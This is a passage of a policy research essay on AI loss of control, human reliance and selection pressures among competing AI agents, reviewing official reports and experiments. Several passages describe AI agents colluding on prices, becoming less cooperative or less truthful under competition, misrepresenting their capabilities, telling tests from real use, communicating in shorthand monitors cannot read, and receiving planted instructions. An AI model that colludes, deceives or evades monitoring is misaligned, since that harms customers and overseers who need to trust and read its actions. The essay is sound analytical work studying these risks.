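The section may in turn have reinforced the field's priorities by leading officials to understand loss of control mainly as AI systems escaping oversight. Later usage is consistent with this. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warning in October 2025 about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines the danger as one system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results.

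This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the Gladstone report used a similar definition almost a year before Bengio's full edition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that policymakers still lacked a shared, usable understanding of the term, even though it appears in Californian and European rules. If the 2025 edition had strongly shaped official thinking, its definitions would probably have caught on more widely. Its remark about the lack of research on passive loss may have encouraged more of that research. Bengio's team most likely followed the field's habits and may have reinforced them a little.

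### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues slightly changed the definition of loss of control, which now covers situations in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The mention of cost brings the definition closer to the UK paper and makes it fit gradual dependence better. For example, a bank that had dismissed its loan officers could hire and train new ones, but might go out of business before they were ready.

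A footnote then limits the section to active scenarios. It attributes passive ones to widespread adoption of AI and over-reliance on it, and notes that the chapter on human autonomy partly discusses similar scenarios. It omits competition, which the previous edition gave as a reason for delegating too much. Outside the footnote, the section addresses gradual scenarios only by noting that hypothetical losses of control vary in how quickly they appear.

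Delegation plays a larger part in the section than the footnote suggests. In the 2025 edition, the risk depends mainly on what AI systems can do and whether they would do it. The 2026 edition adds a third condition, the environment in which people deploy them. A system in a power grid can do more damage than a customer service chatbot. A system is also more dangerous if it has access to the internet and cloud computers, or permission to make payments and run code.

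According to the section, economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage for early adopters influence these decisions. Organisations may also feel pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on a system's permissions. The section refers readers to the passage on less cautious competitors in the risk management chapter. Through this reference, the report connects competition to active loss of control more clearly than either earlier edition did. The section also develops the UK paper's remark that AI systems could gain influence more easily once people had handed over decisions.

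But in this account, delegation is dangerous because the AI system might misuse its access, either through misalignment or on someone's instructions. The analysis would still not cover the two lenders, since their model never acts to undermine anyone.

### Human autonomy and the evidence on reliance

The 2026 edition's chapter on human autonomy defines autonomy as a person's capacity for self-rule. Autonomy requires values that are genuinely one's own, the freedom to act on them, and the competence to understand and plan. The chapter therefore starts with individual users, and its evidence is mostly about whether AI makes them think less, check less or become emotionally dependent.

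In the largest experiment the chapter describes, 2,784 people did a labelling task using suggestions they understood to come from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. The experiment was randomised, which makes it better evidence than a survey of how often people say they check such suggestions.

The finding about effort gives one reason to expect competition to weaken oversight. A company that cuts staff or raises targets leaves each employee less time to correct errors, so more will probably get through. But the experiment tested only individuals, so it provides no evidence that companies with weaker checks gain customers or that other companies copy them.

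Another study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and the chapter doesn't say whether the skill returned with practice. If the result holds more widely, a hospital that gave up AI would be worse at finding tumours than it was before adopting it, which would make it harder for people to take decisions back. This is a small-scale example of the growing disadvantages of human control that the UK paper had predicted.

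A third study, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. The study linked this to cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a tool. This evidence is weaker because participants rated themselves, and because people who think less critically may use AI more.

Much of the rest of the chapter is about AI companions and mental health. According to OpenAI, for example, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Such problems can seriously affect users, but they are weak evidence of whether a ministry or a bank could still overrule its AI systems.

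The chapter discusses society as a whole in four sentences on gaps in the evidence. It says some researchers argue that people with weaker decision-making skills would be less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable. Individual losses of autonomy might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. This is close to the account given by Kasirzadeh, who was by then in the writing group, along with two of the researchers who put forward the gradual disempowerment thesis. The chapter calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and says that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such combined effects.

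That description is fair for a threshold beyond which society breaks down, because nobody has observed or measured one, but it is too dismissive of the earlier steps. The chapter presents evidence that people check less when checking takes effort, and that some lose skills after using AI. It also describes growing pressure on policymakers to adopt AI, and incentives for quick deployment that can leave too little time to evaluate its effects. The active scenarios are also hypothetical, and experts disagree about how likely they are, but they have a section of about eight pages.

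The chapter suggests that organisations run "reliance drills" to find out whether their staff depend too heavily on AI, and these could help to fill the gap. A regulator that collected the results across an industry could see whether companies that failed the drills were gaining customers and imitators, as the selection argument predicts. If all companies instead did worse each year without any change in market share, that would point to a general drift towards dependence.

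## Interacting AI agents in official documents

Many AI agents now interact with one another, unlike the AI models of the two competing lenders in the earlier example. Retailers' pricing agents, for instance, respond to one another in an online marketplace. The outcome depends on all the agents together, and it can be bad even if each agent does what its owner wants. Researchers call the resulting risks multi-agent risks. They are relevant to the selection argument because interaction lets agents gain by making others worse off.

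Official documents covered risks from interacting AI agents in little detail in early 2025 and in much more detail by August 2026. Most of the added material is about agents that fail to work together, with much less about agents that do well by behaving badly, which is the case the selection argument depends on.

### Agents in the January 2025 edition

Bengio and his team allowed for groups of agents when they defined an AI agent, listing "delegating tasks to other agents" as one way for an agent to interact with its environment.

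The main passage on agents, in the part on risk management, deals with one agent at a time. It warns that agents reduce human involvement, which makes accidents more likely. Attackers can hijack an agent by leaving instructions where it will find them, and criminals can use agents to automate scams and hacking. The passage also warns that testing may never establish that an advanced agent is safe if the agent can plan far ahead and tell a test from real use. It doesn't discuss what happens when one agent misunderstands a task another has delegated to it, or when two agents work for owners who want different things.

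Three other passages in the same part would apply to groups of agents, although none mentions them. According to the first, some risks will result from complex interactions between models, people and organisations. The second recommends system safety engineering, the discipline Dobbe drew on to criticise the report. According to the third, existing tests look mainly at the model and neglect the setting in which people use it.

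The reports' shortcomings on interacting agents are partly excusable, given the state of the technology. In late 2024, the best agents could solve 42% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a popular test of fixing software bugs, up from 2% in October 2023. But they still struggled with larger jobs such as writing a whole code library. There was also little research from the leading companies to summarise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the companies' safety papers by topic and found none mainly about multi-agent safety. It cautioned that this understated their work, since Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research.

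The 2025 description is now out of date, because agents often work in large teams. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, use coding agents to write much of its code in parallel. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners.

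### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a paper by Hammond and colleagues that was the fullest account of the subject at that time. No government commissioned it. The paper appeared more than two months after the cut-off for Bengio's 2025 report, so the report couldn't cite it. But the report could have cited earlier work that the paper lists, such as David Manheim's 2019 survey of multi-agent failures and Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. The cut-off explains why the report lacks the paper's typology, but it doesn't fully explain why the report's main passage on agents leaves out interaction.

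The typology starts with the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. For example, two self-driving cars trying to let an ambulance through can block the road if one has learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. When Hammond and colleagues simulated this with language models trained on American and Indian driving rules, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases.

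*Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals reach a wasteful outcome, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. The definition covers wars, lawsuits and fishing fleets that exhaust a shared stock. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when sellers' pricing algorithms keep prices high. One of the paper's case studies is about German petrol stations.

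As AI agents become more capable, they will probably communicate better and so miscoordinate less. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' aims clash with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their aims more effectively.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to these failures:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
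|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that another doesn't, and bluffs or turns down a good deal |
| Network effects | Errors grow as agents pass them on, or many agents share one model's flaws |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favours agents with harmful traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop that nobody can predict or stop in time |
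| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or they carry out threats too rigidly |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or malicious instructions spread from agent to agent |

### Selection pressures among agents

A footnote in the section on selection pressures distinguishes them from competitive pressures, which can exist even where nothing is able to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* does not make this distinction.

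Hammond and colleagues describe selection at two levels. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, which they compare to the development of a single organism. After release, developers, customers and regulators decide which models people use, copy or ban, which is closer to evolution. They regard training as the most important pressure on today's leading systems and expect selection after release to matter more in future. Like Hendrycks, they expect AI to evolve much faster than animals, partly because agents can share what they learn.

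Competition can favour harmful traits if people judge agents against one another. Suppose two trading agents each earn 10, and one can spend 1 on a trick that costs the other 3. Using the trick would leave it with 9 and its rival with 7. That hurts the agent's chances if owners keep the agents that earn the most, but helps if they keep the agents that beat their rivals. Companies that fight over market share judge themselves against their rivals, so they may end up rewarding agents for doing damage.

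Agents can also pick up bad habits from the human writing they are trained on. People often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which makes them worse negotiators, and a model may learn the same assumption. Agents that adapt to each other's weaknesses can acquire new abilities, including unintended ones such as manipulating others through a shared communication channel.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested this kind of selection in 2024, and Hammond and colleagues use their experiment as a case study. Groups of agents played a repeated game in which each agent could gain by not cooperating. Later generations could inherit the strategies of successful players. Agents running Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Agents running GPT-4 started at around 70% and cooperated less over time, and those running Google's Gemini often cooperated less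 than 60% of the time.

The experiment included variation, inheritance and differences in success, but whether selection made agents selfish depended on which model they ran on. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers' choices matter a great deal. But each group ran on a single model, so the experiment can't show whether cooperative agents would survive among less cooperative ones, as they would have to in an open market.

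The section covers all four points on the checklist: agents differ in their dispositions, developers and users copy the successful ones, competition decides which ones succeed, and some of the winning dispositions harm people. Hammond and colleagues note that earlier work by Hendrycks and others applied evolutionary reasoning mainly to firms and states, whereas they apply it to the agents. They are more cautious than Hendrycks, saying only that competition could select for aggressive or deceptive traits in AI. They want researchers to simulate selection pressures and study their effects.

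The AI Risk Repository, a widely used Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of risks from published frameworks, added a category for multi-agent risks in 2025. Its description mentions selection pressures alongside conflict, collusion and cascading failures. The repository is a university project, so listing selection pressures there doesn't give the idea official standing, but an official who consults it for a list of AI risks will come across the term.

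### What financial regulators already knew

Financial authorities worried about interacting machines long before anyone built agents on language models. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-speed trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary market imbalances, though they didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues observe that competition forces trading firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them. These firms had therefore already faced the pressure to delegate that Hendrycks and Kulveit describe.

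The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. The Board warned that financial firms might come to depend on a few suppliers of AI models, chips and cloud services. It also warned that firms using similar models and data might trade, lend and set prices in similar ways, which could make a crisis worse.

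Similarity makes agents more likely to act at the same time. Suppose five funds each have a 1% chance of deciding to sell everything on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that all five sell on the same day is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same model and the same data, it is one in a hundred. Each fund's own chance of selling is still 1%, so a regulator who inspected them one by one would see no change.

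The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same two concerns in an April 2025 issue of *Financial Stability in Focus* about AI. It added that a trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are in turmoil, and then act to make turmoil more likely. Models might also learn to collude without anyone intending it.

These warnings give more weight to agents' effects on one another than the main passage on agents in the 2025 edition does. However, the warnings about shared suppliers and similar behaviour depend on agents being alike, while selection requires them to differ. The Bank's trading model comes closer to selection because it profits from harmful behaviour, but the Bank describes one model learning. This would become selection if the model's owner grew as a result, or if rival firms copied the model, which they would have good reason to do.

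Regulators also have a remedy that general AI policy lacks, since stock exchanges can trigger "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Reid and colleagues recommend similar limits on agents' speed and resource use. But they point out that nobody has the authority to halt agents across the open internet, as an exchange can halt trading in its own market.

### Coordination comes first

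Australia's government was among the first to commission work specifically on interacting AI agents. In July 2025, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The study describes the government only as a supporter, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources confirms in its summary (2025) that it commissioned the work.

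The study identifies six ways groups of agents can fail. One agent's error can spread to the others. Agents can misunderstand each other. They can also wrongly guess what another agent knows or will do. If they all run on the same model, they can share its blind spots. They can persuade one another of a false conclusion, which Everingham calls groupthink in *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*. Finally, agents' goals may partly conflict. Only this last failure is closely related to competition, and the study does not list selection among the six.

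The word "governed" in the title helps explain the omission. The study concerns organisations that control all the agents involved, so an organisation that notices an agent misbehaving can switch it off and stop copying it, which is the breeder's role in the domestication debate. Selection would be harder to control among agents belonging to rival firms, a case the 2025 study largely left aside.

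Government testers also concentrated on single agents. In July 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the results of a joint exercise in which bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The tests did not examine how agents interact, so they could reveal an unreliable or dangerous agent, but not one that became dangerous through competition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that commercial secrecy makes tests of interacting agents hard to arrange, because they would involve agents from different companies.

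By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had considerably expanded their coverage of agents. According to Reid and colleagues, the new edition found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail, and that interactions between agents introduce further risks. This fills the main gap in the 2025 passage on agents. In their account, however, the finding concerns agents that malfunction, not agents that prosper by harming others. The edition's remark about "less-cautious competitors" comes in a different chapter and refers to companies.

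The Singapore Consensus followed in July 2026. Singapore's government organised the meeting behind it, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their individual capacities. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including "multi-agent stability", or resilience against failures that arise from interaction itself. It advises developers to set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and to work out how errors might spread or accumulate. It also advises companies that deploy agents to test them together, even if each has passed its own safety tests.

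Other official texts that the companion report cites have much the same emphasis. Guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies warns of unexpected group behaviour and cascading failures. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, lists risks including the spread of false information between agents, deadlock between conflicting agents, and overloaded resources. Singapore's own agent framework warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable effects.

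The principle covers reliability and coordination well but doesn't cover selection. It cites Hammond and colleagues on miscoordination, conflict and collusion but omits the selection pressures described in the same paper. It also mentions Google DeepMind research on learning agents that start to coordinate their actions without communicating. This is a form of adaptation, but the companion report doesn't address whether agents that adapt in harmful ways would replace those that don't.

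The "human oversight" principle, another of the ten, allows companies to relax their approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible advice for a single company, but one whose rivals have already relaxed their checks will be tempted to follow before it has enough evidence, much as Hendrycks predicted. Regulators may therefore need to decide how much evidence is enough, rather than leave each company to judge.

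### Adaptation pressures in the 2026 Australian report

The Gradient Institute's second study, from August 2026, gives the clearest account of selection in any of these government-funded documents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned this study too, and made it the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The government does not guarantee the study's accuracy or commit to any action, so its official standing is limited in much the same way as that of Bengio's report.

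Reid and colleagues divide the use of agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, for example in an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all.

The study warns of "adaptation pressures" from the second tier onwards. When agents interact repeatedly and their rewards depend on how much they extract from each other, the results "select for" strategies that beat their rivals', whether or not the agents' owners approve. The study says this could lead agents to exhaust a shared resource, collude, or destabilise a market by all reacting to the same signal at once.

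For example, suppose a company has 100 purchasing agents, and ten of them get lower prices by bluffing about offers from other suppliers. Every month, the company replaces the ten agents that paid the most with copies of the ten that paid the least. The number of bluffing agents rises by ten a month, so after nine months all 100 bluff, even though no manager asked them to. The company could prevent this by checking how its agents get their prices, but it can't check its suppliers' agents, which may be changing in the same way.

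The study contains most of the selection argument. Strategies differ, some win, and the winners may be harmful. The definition of adaptation pressures doesn't explain how later agents acquire a winning strategy, but another part of the study suggests one way. On the open internet, informal habits can become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and can outlast the agents that started them. New agents then learn the habits from their surroundings. For example, if colluding agents have shaped a shared reputation system to suit themselves, newcomers will treat it as normal.

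Adaptation could also weaken oversight even if no agent is trying to escape it. Agents that communicate in a compressed shorthand may work faster than those that use ordinary language, so the shorthand spreads, and the people monitoring the agents can no longer read the messages. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents to supply a readable explanation as well, but warn that it might not match the agent's actual reasoning.

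The three tiers also help show when AI has moved from breeding to an ecosystem, a question that Boudry and his critics left open. In the first tier, one organisation can remove any agent it dislikes. In the second, an organisation can remove only its own agents and must rely on the shared rules for the rest. In the third, nobody can remove a harmful agent that its owner wants to keep, or one that has copied itself and no longer has an owner in charge. A regulator could use the tiers to decide where selection deserves the most attention, although they do not provide a measurable threshold.

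Researchers have documented agents attacking each other, including 506 attempts to plant malicious instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours. But Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen agents reshape or take over their shared infrastructure on a large scale, and they present those scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts.

Near the end, Reid and colleagues briefly discuss gradual disempowerment, which they list as outside their study's scope and leave for others to investigate. They write that arrangements using only agents may outcompete those that keep a person involved, because they are faster and more efficient. Markets would do little to stop this, because harms such as people losing the ability to direct their own lives barely register as costs to a company. The passage explains why organisations that keep people involved might lose ground more clearly than the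 passages on delegation in the *International AI Safety Report* do.

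## Experiments on competing and interacting AI agents

By 5 December 2024, the cut-off for the January 2025 edition, economists had shown in experiments that pricing algorithms can harm customers through the way they respond to one another. A lack of findings therefore would not justify Bengio's team in saying little about interaction. The main experiments on selection among agents built on language models came after the cut-off, though one missed it by only a few days.

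### Pricing algorithms before the cut-off

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market, each selling a similar product that cost 1 to make. Under ordinary competition both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table estimating how much profit each of 15 prices would bring in the long run, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. After every round it corrected one estimate:

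new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their estimates. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to keep prices high.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a "profit gain":

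Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π̄ is a firm's average profit once the algorithms have settled, πᴺ is its profit under competition, and πᴹ is its profit under monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. The algorithms reached values between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an algorithm may have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. In this case, though, the algorithms had learned to retaliate. If one cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. When the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future retaliation matter much less, the profit gain fell from over 0.8 to 0.16.

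The algorithms typically had to learn for hundreds of thousands of rounds before settling, so it was unclear whether real firms would ever use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, got similar results in runs of only 300 rounds by using OpenAI's GPT-4 in almost the same market. In each round, the model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier, and then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the other firm.

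Fish and colleagues tried two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's with the first.

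The models set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences about price wars in their notes, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war into a model's notes, the model set higher prices. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. A regulator who only questioned the model would therefore have learned little about how two copies of it behave in a market.

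These experiments show harmful interaction but not selection. Both sellers stayed in the market whatever they earned, and nobody copied the more profitable one. Calvano and colleagues expected firms to drop algorithms that performed badly, which would be a kind of selection, but they didn't test this.

Selection could favour low or high prices, depending on how owners compare agents. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different instructions, the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. If owners kept whichever agent beat its direct competitor, the lower-priced seller would spread and customers would benefit. But combined profits were highest when both agents had the other instructions, so an owner who compared many markets might copy those instead.

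Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Average profit was 27.19, about 43% of the way from the competitive level (22.29) to the monopoly level (33.75), or a profit gain of about 0.43. Collusion therefore persisted after two years of progress in AI, though it was milder than with GPT-4. According to *Sticky Collusion* (2026), other researchers have found that language models of different sizes still collude with each other but not with Q-learning algorithms, and that adding sellers generally weakens collusion.

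### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the selection experiment that Hammond and colleagues used as a case study. Their paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, came out in December, apparently around the middle of the month, just too late for Bengio's team to cover it.

Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, played a "donor game". Each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents formed pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount. All the agents grow richer if everyone gives, but each can do better by receiving gifts and giving nothing.

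No two agents met twice, so they could not reciprocate directly. But donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved in the round before. An agent with a bad reputation could therefore receive less.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote a modified strategy of its own. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each model.

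In the original experiment, agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed strong cooperation in only three of five runs, so they cooperated less consistently than the case study suggests. In those three runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A small difference at the start may therefore determine the outcome, though five runs are too few to be confident of this. The decline among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared in all five runs, while agents running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes began to cooperate and then stopped.

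The researchers also tried letting donors spend their own resources to take resources away from a recipient. This option helped the Claude agents, which rarely used it, but left the Gemini agents with fewer resources because they punished one another in 14% of encounters.

It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference belongs in the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they would need another experiment to separate it from selection.

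In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents running on different models fare against each other. They simulated a population of 512 users, each of whom chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models wrote strategies, turned them into code and played against each other. Users then compared themselves with randomly chosen others and were more likely to copy the model and instruction of someone who had earned more.

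In one of the three games, each player could keep one unit or contribute it to a common fund. The fund doubled and the players shared it equally, so everyone earned 2 per round if all contributed and 1 if nobody did. A player who contributed one unit got half of it back in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, which made keeping the unit much more tempting.

In the groups of 64, selfish instructions spread to 89% of users, and average earnings fell to about 1.04. In groups of four, selfish instructions reached 60%, and earnings averaged about 1.65. Small groups helped because some consisted entirely of cooperative agents, who did well together. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative by chance, compared with fewer than one in 18 billion billion groups of 64.

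Selfish instructions also dominated the groups of 64 in the other two games, which involved preventing a disaster and sharing a natural resource. These results are partly a consequence of the design, because the researchers supplied the selfish instructions and the imitation rule, and chose games that usually reward selfishness.

In the common fund game, GPT-5.4 Mini produced the worst results when groups consisted mostly of selfish agents running on the same model. Yet in the mixed population, selfish agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini became the most common type, with 65% of users. Gemini's selfish strategies had worked much better when they played only each other, but they reached just 16%. A developer who makes a more cooperative model may therefore do little for the market as a whole if users switch to a rival that earns them more.

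### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change a model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. The paper appeared in October 2025, ten months after the cut-off for the first full edition.

For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked new messages for false claims and other harmful content.

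El and Zou summarise the results as percentage increases, such as a 7.5% gain in social media engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. For sales and elections, their summary pairs gains with harms from different training runs. The table below uses only the second version of the training, so each gain appears beside the harm from the same run. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

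| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most messages still contained none, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The increase in false claims was also only weakly related to winning, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading although the training barely made them more successful. The researchers compared the trained models with untrained ones, rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so training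 of any kind might explain part of the change.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language increased again, by 18% and 19% on average. This time, disinformation in elections did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

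The gains carried over to real people in the one case the researchers tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The researchers did not test whether customers would still prefer a description after learning that it was false.

This kind of training resembles selection among messages, because the popular ones shape what the model writes next, but it does not involve dishonest firms displacing honest ones. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each attempt. They increasingly misrepresented what they could do, and deceptive strategies transferred to new tasks better than honest ones. Because each agent was revising itself, this was not displacement either. In both experiments, selection among agents would require customers or owners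 to abandon the honest agents and copy the dishonest ones.

### A market that removes bankrupt agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

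Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid 1 unit for every token (a short chunk of text) they wrote. The first agents averaged about 309 tokens per question, so a typical one lost about 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents with instructions to answer briefly, such as "Silence is mandatory", lasted longer, and their instructions spread.

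After 25 rounds, average token use had fallen from 309 to 160, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because selection favoured brevity and the model needs to write out its working to do difficult sums. The agents could not have planned this, because they didn't know how the market rewarded them and received no feedback.

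The researchers also ran a version in which they chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy. In that version, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise could have been due to chance. Rewording the instructions therefore doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, and may even have made the fall smaller. Because it includes this comparison, the experiment is better evidence of selection than the donor game, which had no such comparison.

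In a third version, writing was free but a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit, and average accuracy rose to 94%. Competition helped because failures were visible and costly, as they are in airline safety. Customers can easily check arithmetic but may not be able to check legal advice or a long research report. In markets for that kind of work, companies that save money on computing could plausibly spread worse answers without anyone intending it.

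### What a careful report could have said

The experiments cover different parts of the selection argument:

| Study | Variation | Heredity | Differential success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Sellers had the same design but learned their own strategies | None | None, as both sellers always stayed | Observed: higher prices |
| Fish and colleagues | Built in: two sets of instructions | None | Observed in profits, but no seller left or spread | Observed: higher prices |
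| Vallinder and Hughes | Came from randomness in the models' writing | Built in: new agents read survivors' strategies | Built in: the richest half survived | Observed for some models: less cooperation |
| El and Zou | Came from randomness in the models' writing | Built in: training on popular messages | Simulated audiences chose the winners | Observed in most cases: more false claims |
| Willis and colleagues | Built in: three models, two attitudes | Built in: users copied one another | Built in: higher earners attracted more imitators | Observed: lower earnings for everyone |
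| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | Built in: reworded instructions | Built in: copies of successful instructions | Built in: bankrupt agents left | Observed: more wrong answers |

In January 2025, a careful report could have said that pricing algorithms, including some based on language models, had kept prices high in simulated markets without instructions to collude, and that testing each agent alone might miss this. There was also some evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and earlier of German petrol stations and online sellers to support concerns about pricing software. A shortage of evidence is therefore a poor reason to leave interaction out of the main passage on agents.

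It is a much better excuse for saying little about selection among AI agents. A report in January 2025 could have described such selection as a hypothesis supported by theory and by models of competing companies, but it would also have had to mention contrary evidence. Vallinder and Hughes describe an earlier experiment in which language-model agents ran restaurants in a virtual town, and competition for customers improved what the restaurants offered.

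The second full edition appeared in February 2026, over a year after the donor game results and about four months after those of El and Zou. It could have reported that the amount of cooperation produced by selection among agents depended on the model, and that training models to win over an audience often made them less truthful.

A report written now, in December 2026, could go further and describe simulations in which selection has spread selfish instructions and inaccurate answers. The outcome depends on group size, the available models and what customers pay for. The report would also have to say that the experimenters arranged the copying and replacement. The experiments therefore show what selection can do once it is under way, but they do not measure how strongly it acts on agents in use today.

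Evidence from real markets is still limited. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), companies began using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and they cite a 2026 study that found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This finding fits the worry about high prices, but those firms may differ from others in ways that also affect markups. To test for selection among agents, researchers would need to know which agents companies drop, which they copy, and whether the copied agents treat customers worse.

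## Who took part, what was cited and what policy followed

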